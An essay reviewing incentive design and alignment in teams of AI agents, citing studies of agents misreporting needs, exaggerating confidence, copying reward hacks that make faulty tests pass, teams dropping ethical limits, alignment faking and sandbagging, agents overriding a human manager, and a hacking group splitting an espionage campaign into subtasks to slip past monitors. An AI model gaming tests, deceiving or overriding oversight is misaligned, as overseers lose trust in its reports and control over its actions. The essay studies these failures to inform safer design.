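Agents gain by exaggerating their needs when compute is free to them, as the second agent did in the first section, but by understating them when they have to pay. The lead therefore can't correct the reports by assuming that agents always exaggerate. The problem is smaller in large teams, because one agent has little influence on the price. If 100 agents like these shared 600 units, the claim of 16x − x² would lower the price only to 5.96, and the first agent's score would fall to about 45.

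### Making truth the best report

Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, designed payments that remove the gain from misreporting. In the compute example, they work as follows:

1. Each agent reports a value formula to the lead.
2. The lead chooses the split with the highest total reported value.
3. Each agent does its work and receives the value it actually produces, plus the value the other agent reported for its own share.
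4. The lead can subtract a charge, as long as the agent's own report doesn't affect it.

To see why an agent does best by reporting truthfully, let v be its true value for a given split, and let R be the total value the other agents report for that split.

1. The agent receives v + R for the split the lead chooses, minus a charge it can't affect. Its report matters only because it influences which split the lead chooses.
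2. If the agent reports v truthfully, the lead chooses the split with the highest v + R, which is also the best split for the agent.
3. Any other report leads either to the same split or to one where v + R is no higher, so the agent can't gain from it.

The proof holds even if the other reports are false. If both agents are truthful, the first receives 91 + 55 = 146. If the first agent instead claims 16x − x², it receives 84 + 60 = 144, so it loses as much as G does. If the second agent exaggerates and reports 20y − y², the first still does best by telling the truth, which gives it 84 + 84 = 168. The second agent then receives 60 + 84 = 144, but would have received 146 by telling the truth.

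The agent must receive the value it actually produces, not the value it reports, or it could increase its payment by exaggerating. This also gives it a reason to do the work well, but someone has to measure the value correctly.

A common choice for the charge is the value the others could have achieved without the agent. For the first agent this is 64, so it receives 146 − 64 = 82, its difference reward calculated from the reports. Equivalently, it receives its own 91 minus the 9 that the second agent loses because of the first agent's compute use. The first four units don't add to this loss because the second agent wouldn't use them.

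| Unit taken by the first agent | Worth to the first agent | Charge, equal to the second agent's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth | 11 | 1 |
| Sixth | 9 | 3 |
| Seventh | 7 | 5 |
| Eighth | 5 | 7 |

The first agent wants to stop at seven units. It can't lower these charges by understating its own value, because they depend only on the second agent's report.

### Deficits, collusion and free riding

Without the charge, the organisation would pay each agent 146 for work worth 146 in total. With it, each agent pays 9, and the organisation has to keep the total of 18, because returning it on the basis of the reports could change the agents' incentives. Groves suggested treating the payments as "success indicators" instead of money, so that they don't have to add up to a particular total. As with difference rewards, the imbalance matters only if the payments are real money, for example if they go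 to outside companies that supply the agents.

Pratt and Zeckhauser (1987), in *Incentive-based Decentralization*, balance the payments by charging agents for their expected effects on others. In their example, an upstream firm can halve the damage to a downstream firm by treating its waste. Only the upstream firm knows the cost of treatment, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Only the downstream firm knows the full damage, r, which is between 1 and 2. If the downstream firm reports damage of s, it pays the upstream firm s/2 for treatment, so the upstream firm treats the waste whenever this costs less than s/2. This payment alone would give the downstream firm a reason to understate the damage. The upstream firm therefore pays it s²/8, which is the upstream firm's expected profit from the report. The downstream firm now does best by reporting s = r, and all the money stays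 between the two firms. But telling the truth is best only if the other firm also behaves as intended and both start with the same beliefs about the probabilities.

Payments of this type don't work if one party has private information that directly affects another's outcome and that nobody else can check. Pratt and Zeckhauser give the example of a polluter that alone knows how harmful its emissions are on a particular day. A coding agent that knows about a hidden fault in its own work could create the same problem for the agents that use that work.

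Agents can also collude. Suppose two agents would each gain 3 from upgrading a shared library and a third would lose 10, so the upgrade should not go ahead. If the first two both claim to gain 11, reported gains exceed reported losses by 12 and the lead approves the upgrade. Neither agent pays anything, because the other's claim alone would have outweighed the third agent's loss. G falls by 4, even though neither agent could have gained by lying alone.

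A different problem arises when agents have to divide exactly what they produce among themselves. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied teams whose members can't observe each other's effort. Suppose each of two agents adds 10 to output for every unit of effort, and e units of effort cost an agent e²/2. The best plan is 10 units of effort each, which produces 200 at a cost of 100, a net gain of 100. If the agents split the output equally, each receives only 5 for an extra unit of effort, so each stops at 5 units and the net gain falls to 75.

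Unequal shares don't solve this, because an agent makes the right effort only if it receives the full 10 for its last unit of effort, and two agents can't both receive all of the same output. One solution is to pay each agent 100 if output reaches 200 and nothing if it falls short. An agent that slacks then loses its whole payment. But after a shortfall, the agents would want to share whatever they had produced, so someone outside the team has to keep it. Holmström saw this as a reason to separate ownership from labour. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that a team of agents who dislike risk can sometimes do without the outsider by punishing all but one member after a poor result.

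This restriction disappears if the organisation only gives its agents scores, because it can credit each one with all of G.

### Do AI agents need incentives?

One view is that an organisation does not need such payments because it writes the agents' goals. The first agent understated its value only because it was scored on value minus charges. It has no personal use for compute or money, and the organisation can rewrite its instructions in seconds. If instructed to report accurately and use what it receives, it gains nothing from a false report. The organisation still has to combine what different agents know, but team theory already addresses that problem.

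Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, tested procedures that pair up participants according to their stated preferences. Under two of these procedures, language models reported their preferences truthfully much more often than people had in comparable experiments. However, a procedure under which participants can never gain by lying did not always produce more truthful reports than one without that guarantee. This suggests that the models were often truthful for reasons other than a calculation of what they would gain.

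Models respond to stated incentives. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), six agents competed for two places by stating how confident they were in their search results. When selection brought a benefit, average confidence rose by 0.218 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 95.8% of the agents that could move past the cutoff by exaggerating did so. Adding a score for accuracy reduced this to 51.6%. The score did not eliminate exaggeration because its penalty grows with the square of the error. At a weight of 1, the penalty for overstating confidence by 0.05 is only 0.0025, while crossing the cutoff brings the whole benefit of selection.

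In a further test, a tool showed agents the expected payoff of each possible report. With the accuracy score alone, 75.3% still crossed the cutoff. Deducting the benefit of selection cut this to 2.1%, and adding a Groves-style charge cut it to 0.8%. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from removing a reward that the experimenters had introduced. An organisation can often remove that incentive more simply by not rewarding agents for being selected.

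The opposing view is that a prompt doesn't determine everything an agent pursues. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) note that an AI agent's preferences and abilities emerge from training, and that its designer doesn't fully know either. They cite models that pretended to share their trainers' aims and models that deliberately did badly on tests. On this view, an organisation should design good rules for its agents without relying on knowledge of their inner workings, just as an auctioneer can for bidders without knowing how their brains work. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) add that treating agents as rational will become more accurate as agents improve. They also acknowledge that an organisation can program an agent's objective, which gives it more control than an employer has over a worker.

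AI agents may even be easier to motivate than people, because large rewards don't have to cost money. Bergemann and colleagues use this in a scheme that scores agents' reports against each other. In a code-review version of their example, a program is equally likely to be sound or faulty. If it is sound, neither of two reviewers finds a fault, and if it is faulty, exactly one does. Both reviewers prefer to approve the program. The organisation scores each reviewer as follows.

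| Reviewer's report | Other reports no fault | Other reports a fault |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Fault | 1 | −1 |

A reviewer that finds a fault knows that the other found none, so it expects a reward of 1 for reporting the fault and 7/9 for hiding it. A reviewer that finds nothing thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other also found nothing, and expects 5/9 for saying so and 1/3 for inventing a fault. A further reward cancels the reviewers' preference for approval, and an unlimited penalty makes them follow the resulting decision.

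The scheme can work without the organisation checking the program itself, but the organisation must know which types of agent it might face, what each type wants and what each expects of the others. The scheme is also vulnerable to collusion. If the reviewers agreed always to report no fault, they would average 7/9 each instead of 2/3.

Small errors in what the organisation knows can have large effects. Zhou and colleagues ran simulations in which agents chose the report with the highest payoff and the organisation's estimate of the benefit of selection was off by 5%. The system selected exactly the right agents in only 46.5% of cases with the Groves-style charge, and in about 15% without it. If training has left an agent with an unknown goal, payments that don't account for that goal may not produce honest reports.

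Asking agents about themselves may not help. Bergemann and colleagues consider an organisation that sets an agent's permissions according to how capable it appears in tests, where agents can hide abilities but can't fake ones they lack. If more capable agents are also better aligned, the organisation can do as well as if it knew each agent's type, but if they are worse aligned, it can do no better than by giving every agent the same permissions.

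Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, asks whether market prices could restrain agents with goals of their own. In the model, an agent values both its firm's profit and a proxy score, which it can raise by, for example, passing a test without solving the problem behind it. It divides its computing capacity between the two. If agents throughout the economy divert capacity to the proxy, firms need fewer workers and wages fall. Useful AI work then becomes more profitable at the margin, which draws some capacity back. But diversion also raises the risk of a common loss that reduces profits without affecting the proxy score, which encourages more diversion. The economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of diversion.

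This discipline works only because the agent already values profit. Checking agents more closely also has a limited effect, because if every firm does so, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable. Pinter asked frontier AI models to estimate the quantities in the economic model, and their central estimates implied fairly little diversion. These estimates were the AI models' judgements, not measurements of what agents do.

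Payment might matter more for the companies that supply agents. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen consider a user who can't see whether a supplier answered with a cheap model or a better, more expensive one. They describe a contract under which the user inspects only short answers, pays for the good ones, and pays a small amount for long answers. It left the user 14% better off than a contract based on length alone. The calculation used recorded answers from older models and assumed that the supplier maximises profit, so it doesn't show that a model itself responds to payment.

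An organisation should therefore remove any conflicts its own scoring creates before designing payments to offset them. Whether an agent then follows its instructions is an empirical question.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether they would cheat. Each agent worked without pay on a programming problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade agents to write code aimed at particular tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by recognising the test's input and returning the expected wrong answer.

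Among agents running on gpt-5.6-luna, 7% cheated when working alone. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which the software labelled "accepted" if they passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The jump from 7% to 94% overstates the effect of seeing the cheat. The team instructions also said that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted, and this sentence alone led 30 of 68 single agents to cheat. Another experiment gives a cleaner comparison by varying the number of accepted cheats in the record.

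| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. Vaid notes that other researchers found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

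An accepted cheat seems to influence other agents both by suggesting that cheating is allowed and by showing them how to do it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%, which suggests that permission matters. But 68% is still high, and agents also copied cheats that were never recorded as approved. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. Catching a cheat is therefore not enough to stop other agents from cheating if they can still read it.

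Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had accepted the cheat. After a chat message named the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents still cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when it was labelled as accepted in the record. In another experiment with unlabelled submissions, 61 of 80 agents cheated with no warning, 12 with one warning and 2 with two. A warning written as a note in the record had almost no effect.

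Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of several networks of 256, where agents saw the work of six neighbours without any labels. Over four rounds, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30%, but when honest agents posted warnings, the final share was 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the others 2%. Cheating did not carry over to the networks' second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But in a separate experiment, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had not.

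The fourth condition, that agents report truthfully and pursue the objectives they receive, therefore depends on the team as well as each agent. An organisation that tested these agents one at a time could conclude that they nearly always follow the rule, then put them in a team where most of them break it. The organisation is partly at fault, because its software accepted a cheat that its instructions forbade. But most of the models tested often ignored an explicit prohibition, so writing the right goal into a prompt is not always enough.

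Groves payments would not have solved this problem, because they reward an agent for the value it produces and the faulty test measured that value. A cheating agent would have earned more than an honest one. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests and giving honest agents a way to warn the team before work is accepted.

All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. It is harder to tell how strongly cheating spreads in real use. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses agents sharing exploits on a message board in one case. The agents probably wouldn't have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the messages may have mainly reinforced what they were doing.

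## Requirements lost when a task is divided

Most of the agents that cheated in Vaid's experiments broke a rule stated in their instructions. Agents can also do harm while following their instructions exactly, if whoever divided the task left a requirement out of every brief.

In the compute example, suppose each unit that the first agent uses also causes harm worth 8 to the organisation, perhaps because its work exposes customers' personal data. The organisation counts this harm in G, which becomes

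G = (20x − x²) + (16y − y²) − 8x,

but neither agent's brief mentions it. The agents respond to the usual price of 6 and settle on 7 and 5. The best split is now 5 and 7.

| Split | Value counted in the briefs | Harm | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 and 5 | 146 | 56 | 90 |
| 5 and 7 | 138 | 40 | 98 |

Leaving the harm out of the briefs has the same effect as pricing it at zero, when the right price is 8 per unit. Anyone who judged the two splits by the agents' own objectives would pick the worse one.

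The omission also makes extra compute look more valuable than it is. A thirteenth unit appears to add 5.5, but the first agent would take half of the unit and cause another 4 in harm, so the true gain is 1.5. An organisation offered the unit for 5 would rent it and lose 3.5.

### Work that nobody measures

Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, studied the same problem in employment. Employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to bonuses. They argued that this happens because most jobs have several parts, and only some are easy to measure. If a school pays teachers for test scores, teachers will spend less time on whatever the tests leave out.

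Suppose a coding agent divides 10 hours between making a program faster, which tests can measure, and making it more secure, which nobody measures. Spending h hours on either part is worth 20h − h² to the organisation. If the agent has no reason to favour one part, it can do what the organisation asks and spend 5 hours on each, for a total G of 150. If it earns even a tiny bonus for speed, it does best by spending all 10 hours on speed, and G falls to 100, even though the bonus rewards something the organisation wants.

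In Holmström and Milgrom's model, an employer can also put the measurable tasks in one job and the rest in another, then offer a strong bonus only in the first.

An instruction to maximise speed affects a language model much as a bonus for speed affects an employee. But developers train models to avoid harm in general, so an agent might respect a requirement that its brief omits. If every agent did this, dividing the task would lose no requirements.

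### Twelve tasks for teams and single agents

In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), several of them at Anthropic, tested whether teams of AI agents behave as well as a single agent. They gave the same 12 tasks to both.

Ten of the tasks were requests to a consultancy, each modelled on an enforcement action by a US federal agency. One was based on Countrywide Financial's $335 million settlement over discriminatory lending. In it, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25% in 18 months. Its most profitable customers include poorer households and some minority communities, who often extend their loans, refinance or pay late fees. The agents on the consultancy team had roles such as research director, cost analyst and web-search intern, and communicated by email. A communication director wrote the final proposal.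 The single agent received the same request and a list of roles, and had to simulate the team's deliberations before writing its own proposal.

The other two tasks were software projects. A project manager agent split the work into tickets for coding agents, which approved one another's code. One program had to recommend the 50 news articles that would get the most views, while keeping misinformation below 5%. The other had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. Shen and colleagues designed both tasks so that the business goal conflicted with the ethical one. For instance, they gave misinformation more views on average in the news data.

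They scored the software by running it on data the agents had not seen. For the proposals, they averaged scores given by seven models from different providers. The business score covered originality, savings and speed, among other things. The ethics score used eight criteria, including privacy, discrimination and fair treatment, adapted from the constitution Anthropic wrote for its Claude models.

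With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents on business goals and worse on ethics. *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, a shorter account of the work, reports that on the bank's request the single agent scored 0.1 out of 1 on business and 1.0 on ethics, while the team scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics.

Refusals explain some of this. A single agent often refused a request or proposed something entirely different, which earned it high marks for ethics and low marks for business. Across the ten consultancy tasks, single agents led by 2.92 points on the 7-point ethics scale. When Shen and colleagues removed all the refusals, the lead fell by only about 22%, to 2.27 points. Single agents therefore wrote more ethical proposals even when they did what the client asked.

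Human graders found the gap too. Shen and colleagues paid people to rate 74 of the proposals without telling them which came from teams. The raters were told to judge what would happen if a company carried out the proposal, and to give no credit for cautious wording. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents 0.72 and teams 0.38, compared with 0.85 and 0.42 from the AI graders. The raters were not ethicists. Only one person rated each proposal, so the study didn't measure how often people would disagree about the same one.

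### How the teams lost the requirement

In one run of the news task, an agent wrote documentation stating that the program should minimise misinformation. Another agent wrote the code that ranked the articles, using the formula

priority = 0.7 × misinformation score + 0.3 × confidence.

The formula puts the least reliable articles first. That would make sense in a tool that selects articles for fact-checkers, so the agent may have misunderstood what its part was for. Neither agent saw the other's work. Of the 50 articles the program recommended, 88% were misinformation, and together they had 4.1 million views.

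A single agent on the same task used a different formula:

score = engagement × (1 − 0.7 × misinformation risk).

Suppose a false article has an engagement of 10 and a risk of 0.9, while a reliable one has an engagement of 6 and a risk of 0.1. The false article scores 3.7 and the reliable one scores 5.58, so the reliable article ranks higher. This program's recommendations had 2.7 million views and contained 20% misinformation, which is still four times the limit, but the agent that knew about the limit also wrote the ranking code.

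The consultancy teams narrowed their tasks in a similar way. An agent assigned to project revenue did so and left others to consider whether the bank should earn it. Some agents did look at the whole request and object, but their objections often had little effect because the agents that continued work on the proposal ignored the objectors' emails or stopped writing to them. These objectors lost influence even though they spoke up, whereas the minority in Mansuri and colleagues' experiments lost it by hiding its view.

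In response to the bank's request, one team proposed finding customers in postcodes with household incomes below $45,000 and selling them loans with 18-month refinancing cycles. When some of its agents raised ethical concerns, the team added a plan to document business reasons for the strategy in case regulators asked. The proposal scored 5.5 out of 7 on business and 2.5 on ethics. Shen and colleagues suggest that training agents to be helpful contributes to such outcomes, because agents tend to add caveats to another agent's bad idea instead of rejecting it.

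Formal review could fail too. In another run of the news task, a coding agent with no instructions about misinformation devised a strategy that maximised it. It asked for approval from an agent that had written a more balanced ranking method, and that agent approved the strategy without mentioning the conflict. Reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve work that passed, without comparing it with their own.

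*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of recent research, attributes the teams' lower ethics scores to diffusion of responsibility. That explanation fits the consultancy, where several agents knew about a problem and none stopped it. It fits the coding agent less well, because nobody had given that agent the responsibility.

Better search may also explain some of the gap. Project managers sometimes had several agents try different approaches to the same problem, and teams used a wider variety of methods on the sepsis task. A team that explores more options will find more profitable ones, and if the profit measure leaves out harm, some of those will be more harmful. On both the bank's request and the sepsis task, the wider search also helped teams find solutions with high ethics scores and middling business scores, which a real client might well prefer.

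### The model matters more than the organisation chart

To test whether a different structure would help, Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents. Some were hierarchies, some sent everything through a central agent, and others were flat or random. The agents' roles and who could email whom also varied. In some teams, some agents had prompts that encouraged them to ignore ethics.

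Team structure made little difference, though hierarchies and teams with a central agent scored slightly lower on both business and ethics. The share of agents with ordinary prompts mattered more. A higher share raised ethics scores and lowered business scores. The teams with the best trade-offs had either only ordinary agents or only agents told to ignore ethics. Adding a few agents told to ignore ethics to an ordinary team lowered its ethics score without a matching gain in its business score.

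Team size had a limited effect in the software tasks. With Opus 4.1, a single agent scored about 0.95 on ethics, while teams of two, four and eight all scored between roughly 0.75 and 0.85, so most of the loss came from dividing the work between even two agents.

Changing the model had a much larger effect. The table compares Opus 4.1, which Anthropic released in August 2025, with Opus 4.5, released that November. Each number is the team's score minus the single agent's, where both are scored from 0 to 1.

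| Setting | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| Sepsis | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |
| News | −0.142 | No clear change | +0.087 | No clear change |

With Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly closed in the consultancy and on the sepsis task, and the teams' business advantage disappeared. The older teams probably scored as "more effective" largely because they were willing to do what a single agent wouldn't. The scoring encouraged this, since proposals lost marks on the business rubric for addressing a more ethical problem than the client's. On the news task, Opus 4.5 improved the ethics of single agents and teams by similar amounts, so the gap remained. Despite the better averages, Opus 4.5 teams still produced a few proposals with very low ethics scores on two consultancy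 tasks, one about an election campaign and the other about a car plant.

Shen and colleagues think that extra safety training may explain the improvement, since Anthropic had tested Opus 4.5 on agent tasks involving email, but they didn't test this. Better handling of email can't be the whole reason, because the gap also nearly closed on the sepsis task, where the agents used tickets.

OpenAI models showed no similar gap. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even when working alone, so there was little room for teams to score lower. GPT-5-mini teams often failed to send emails in the right format and were much less effective than single agents. These results leave open whether teams of capable, well-behaved models lose requirements.

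The comparison also depends on the standard used. Shen and colleagues define misalignment as a departure from how the aligned single agent behaves, and they grade proposals against the principles Anthropic uses to train Claude. A single Claude model therefore starts with an advantage. The software scores avoid this problem because they count things like missed sepsis cases, but they don't settle how to weigh missed cases against cost. With Opus 4.5, single agents on the sepsis task mostly used a simple prompt that led the program to treat every patient. This missed almost no cases and scored below 0.2 on cost. The hospital had asked for lower costs as well as safe care, so these agents had also dropped a requirement. The teams treated patients more selectively, which saved money but missed more cases. Whether that is worse depends on how much the hospital would pay to avoid a missed case,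 which wasn't specified in the task.

The experiments are therefore good evidence that dividing a task can lose a requirement that a single agent would have respected. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happens in practice, because the researchers chose tasks in which profit and ethics conflict, and the models are now old.

### Safe agents in an unsafe group

People can also remove a requirement on purpose. The Cooperative AI Foundation describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 had Claude break a cyber-espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, then passed these to other Claude agents. An agent that would have refused to attack a company might agree to scan a list of addresses. Makins and colleagues, whom the foundation cites, showed that monitors miss such attacks if they examine each agent's record separately.

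A group may thus carry out a harmful request even if all its members refuse harmful requests. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves a similar result about corrigibility, which means allowing people to correct an agent or switch it off.

The starting point is a game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017. An agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a person to approve or block the action. If the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −8, acting is worth 1 on average and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 5 on average if the person always approves the action when it would help and blocks it when it would do harm. An agent that is unsure what people want therefore has a reason to wait.

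If the person sometimes makes mistakes, waiting is less attractive. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the agent's belief about the action's value is normally distributed, with mean μ and variance σ². They prove that the agent waits when

|μ| ≤ σ²/(2β),

where β measures how error-prone the person is. If σ² and β are both 1, the agent waits when it expects a value between −0.5 and 0.5. Above that range it acts, and below it the agent switches itself off.

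Now suppose there are two agents, each with its own action. If the total value is the sum of the two actions' values, each agent will still wait if it would have waited alone. The other agent's choice adds the same amount to each of its three options, so it doesn't change which option is best.

This can fail when the actions interact. In the paper's example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can block either campaign unless its agent overrides the manager. If both campaigns run, the firm splits its budget between them, so its profit is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to make 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48, with a variance of 1. The first agent expects the following profits.

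| First agent's choice | Second launches | Second waits | Second scraps its campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | −0.10 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Wait | −0.18 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Scrap its campaign | −0.48 | 0.01 | 0 |

If the second campaign is ruled out, the first agent waits, because it values waiting at 0.49 and launching at 0.48. Otherwise it launches, because waiting would let the manager run only the second campaign, which the first agent expects to lose money. The second agent then does best by launching too. Both agents override the manager, though each would have waited if it were alone.

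Both agents pursue the firm's profit and disagree only about the facts, so giving them G as their objective doesn't prevent this failure. Agents with identical beliefs can fail as well. Suppose each expects its own action to be worth 0.4, and the two actions together are worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values. If an agent expects the other to wait, it waits too, because 0.4 is below the threshold of 0.5. If it expects the other to act, it also acts, because its own action is then worth 0.55.

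Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, studied some special cases, including one in which the other agent is an adversary. They worked out what the defending agent must believe about the game and about people's rationality to ask for supervision.

These results are about idealised agents that choose at the same time without communicating, and Agrawal and colleagues didn't test language models. An organisation can use a simpler defence than changing its agents' beliefs: it can have software block the launch of any campaign the manager hasn't approved, which removes the option of overriding the manager.

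### Putting the requirement back

Shen and colleagues leave remedies such as monitoring agents and organisation-wide constraints to future work, so the argument for any remedy is mostly inferred from the failures.

Repeating the requirement in every brief takes the fewest tokens of these remedies. At 100 tokens per brief, a team of 50 agents would need 5,000. Repetition would probably have prevented the failure in the run where a coding agent had no instructions about misinformation. It works less well when the requirement limits a total across all the agents. For example, a 5% limit allows two pieces of misinformation in a list of 50 articles. If five agents each choose ten articles, a 5% limit in each brief would allow none, while "at most two" in each brief would allow ten in total. The lead has to divide the allowance among the agents, or software has to keep count, as it did for Heng's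 teams.

A price suits harms that are a matter of degree. In the compute example, if the first agent pays an extra 8 per unit for the harm its compute use causes, it takes 5 units and the ordinary price of compute falls from 6 to 2. The charge doesn't have to be exact. A charge of 6 gives a split of 5.5 and 6.5 and a G of 97.5, only 0.5 below the best, while having no charge leaves G 8 below the best. But someone has to measure the harm, and if the measure covers only part of it, the agents may shift to causing the harm it misses, which is Holmström and Milgrom's problem again.

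Prices are also wrong for a requirement that no profit should outweigh. A bank that put a price on illegal discrimination would be telling its agents to discriminate whenever the profit exceeded the price. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, ranks requirements instead. An agent's objective has separate parts for deferring to people, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, limiting its impact and doing the task. These are weighted so that no amount of success at the task can make up for a loss on the parts ranked above it. Nayebi proves a guarantee of corrigibility that extends to agents that create other agents and allows for small errors in learning the objectives. An agent with this ranking would wait for the marketing manager whatever it thought of the other campaign. Writing "safety comes first" in a prompt doesn't give a language model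 such an objective, so the proof doesn't cover agents that only have written instructions.

Another option is to keep one agent responsible for the whole task. Strange Loop Canon's *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations* reports an experiment in which a team drifted into a false account of its situation, while a single agent in the same scenario did not. It suggests having one agent track the overall state and direct the others. That agent has to hold more in its context window, which loses some of the benefit of dividing the work. An agent that sees the whole task can also still lose a requirement. The project managers in Shen and colleagues' software teams received the full request, including the limit on misinformation, and some still wrote tickets that left it out.

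Checking the finished product doesn't depend on how the lead divided the task. Running the news program on a few hundred labelled articles would have exposed a list that was 88% misinformation. AI graders may be able to do this kind of check for written work, since they read only the final proposals and their scores agreed moderately well with people's (rank correlation 0.57). A late check can mean redoing a lot of work, and it can't prevent harm that agents cause along the way, such as leaking data.

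For most tasks, it probably makes sense to repeat the requirement in each brief and also check the result at the end. Whoever writes the final check should work from the original request, because a check based on the briefs would miss anything they left out. The checker also needs the power to stop the work. Some of the consultancy's agents saw what was wrong with the loan proposal but could only send an email.

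## Races between agents of the same organisation

Agents can also lower G by reacting to one another. In a race, each agent escalates because the others do, so all of them spend more and G falls.

Suppose two agents share a queue that can process work worth 100, and each agent's share of that work equals its share of the requests. Each request uses resources worth 1. If each agent sends one request, they split the work equally and G is 98. But an agent whose rival sends one request does best by sending 9, which wins it 90% of the work. If the rival also sends 9, the best reply is 21, and the best reply to 21 is about 25. Once both send 25, neither gains by sending more or fewer. They still split the work equally, but their requests use resources worth 50, so G is 50. With ten agents, the requests would use resources worth 90.

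Races inside an organisation commonly start when agents share a resource that is free to use, are rewarded for how they rank against each other, or receive conflicting instructions. Using copies of a single model adds a further risk, because they tend to make the same choice at the same time.

### Too many users of one queue

Crowding can reduce the value of a resource even if no agent sends extra requests. Suppose an organisation has 20 agents and n of them use a queue. Those n agents share a total output of 10n − n² equally, so each gets 10 − n, while an agent that stays out gets nothing.

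| Users | Output per user | G | Loss the last user causes the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 24 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | 24 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Agents keep joining as long as they gain something. The ninth agent gains 1 and a tenth would gain nothing, so agents stop joining at nine, where G is 9. The best number is five, where G is 25.

A charge of 4 per user reduces the number of users to five, because the fifth keeps 5 − 4 = 1 and a sixth would keep nothing. The charge equals the loss that each of the five imposes on the rest. If one left, the other four would get 6 each instead of 5, a total gain of 4. After the charge, the fifth user's gain of 1 is exactly what it adds to G, so the charge has turned its local objective into a difference reward. The charge covers the harm that users do to one another, whereas a shadow price rations a fixed supply.

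A rough figure for the charge is enough, as it was for the charge for harm in the compute example. A charge of 2 leads to seven users and a charge of 6 leads to three, but G is 21 in both cases.

A race begins when agents respond to poor service by asking more often, instead of becoming less keen to join as the queue fills up. Anthropic saw this in an August 2026 study that asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that requested service 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, or about one for every 20,500 requests. A single program making 30 requests a second would need 22 hours to send that many.

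Other experiments with shared resources have had mixed results. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reports that most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a renewable resource in an earlier test called GovSim. But Yao, Chen and Zhang found in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) that agents sharing network capacity tended to cooperate when their prompts covered several rounds and made clear that one agent's gain wasn't another's loss. They warn that their results depend on the prompt and the model.

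### Rewards for rank

An organisation that rewards agents for beating each other can start a race even if they share no resource. The economists Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen analysed such tournaments in 1981 to explain why firms often promote whoever did best instead of paying for output. Firms can find it easier to see who did better than to measure by how much, and luck that affects everyone equally doesn't affect the ranking. A larger gap between the winner's and the loser's prize makes both contestants work harder.

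However, an agent can also improve its rank by lowering a rival's output. Suppose two agents each have 10 hours. Working for h hours produces 20h − h², and each hour of sabotage destroys 8 of the other agent's output. After 6 hours, more work would add less than 8 per hour, so an agent that only wants to finish ahead works for 6 hours and spends the other 4 on sabotage. If both agents do this, each produces 84 and loses 32, so they tie and G is 104. If both had worked for all 10 hours, they would still have tied, but G would have been 200.

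Lazear showed in 1989 that firms may do better with more equal pay when workers can harm each other's results, because a smaller prize for outperforming colleagues weakens the motive to sabotage them as well as the motive to work. An organisation of AI agents probably faces this trade-off less often, since an agent usually works without a prize.

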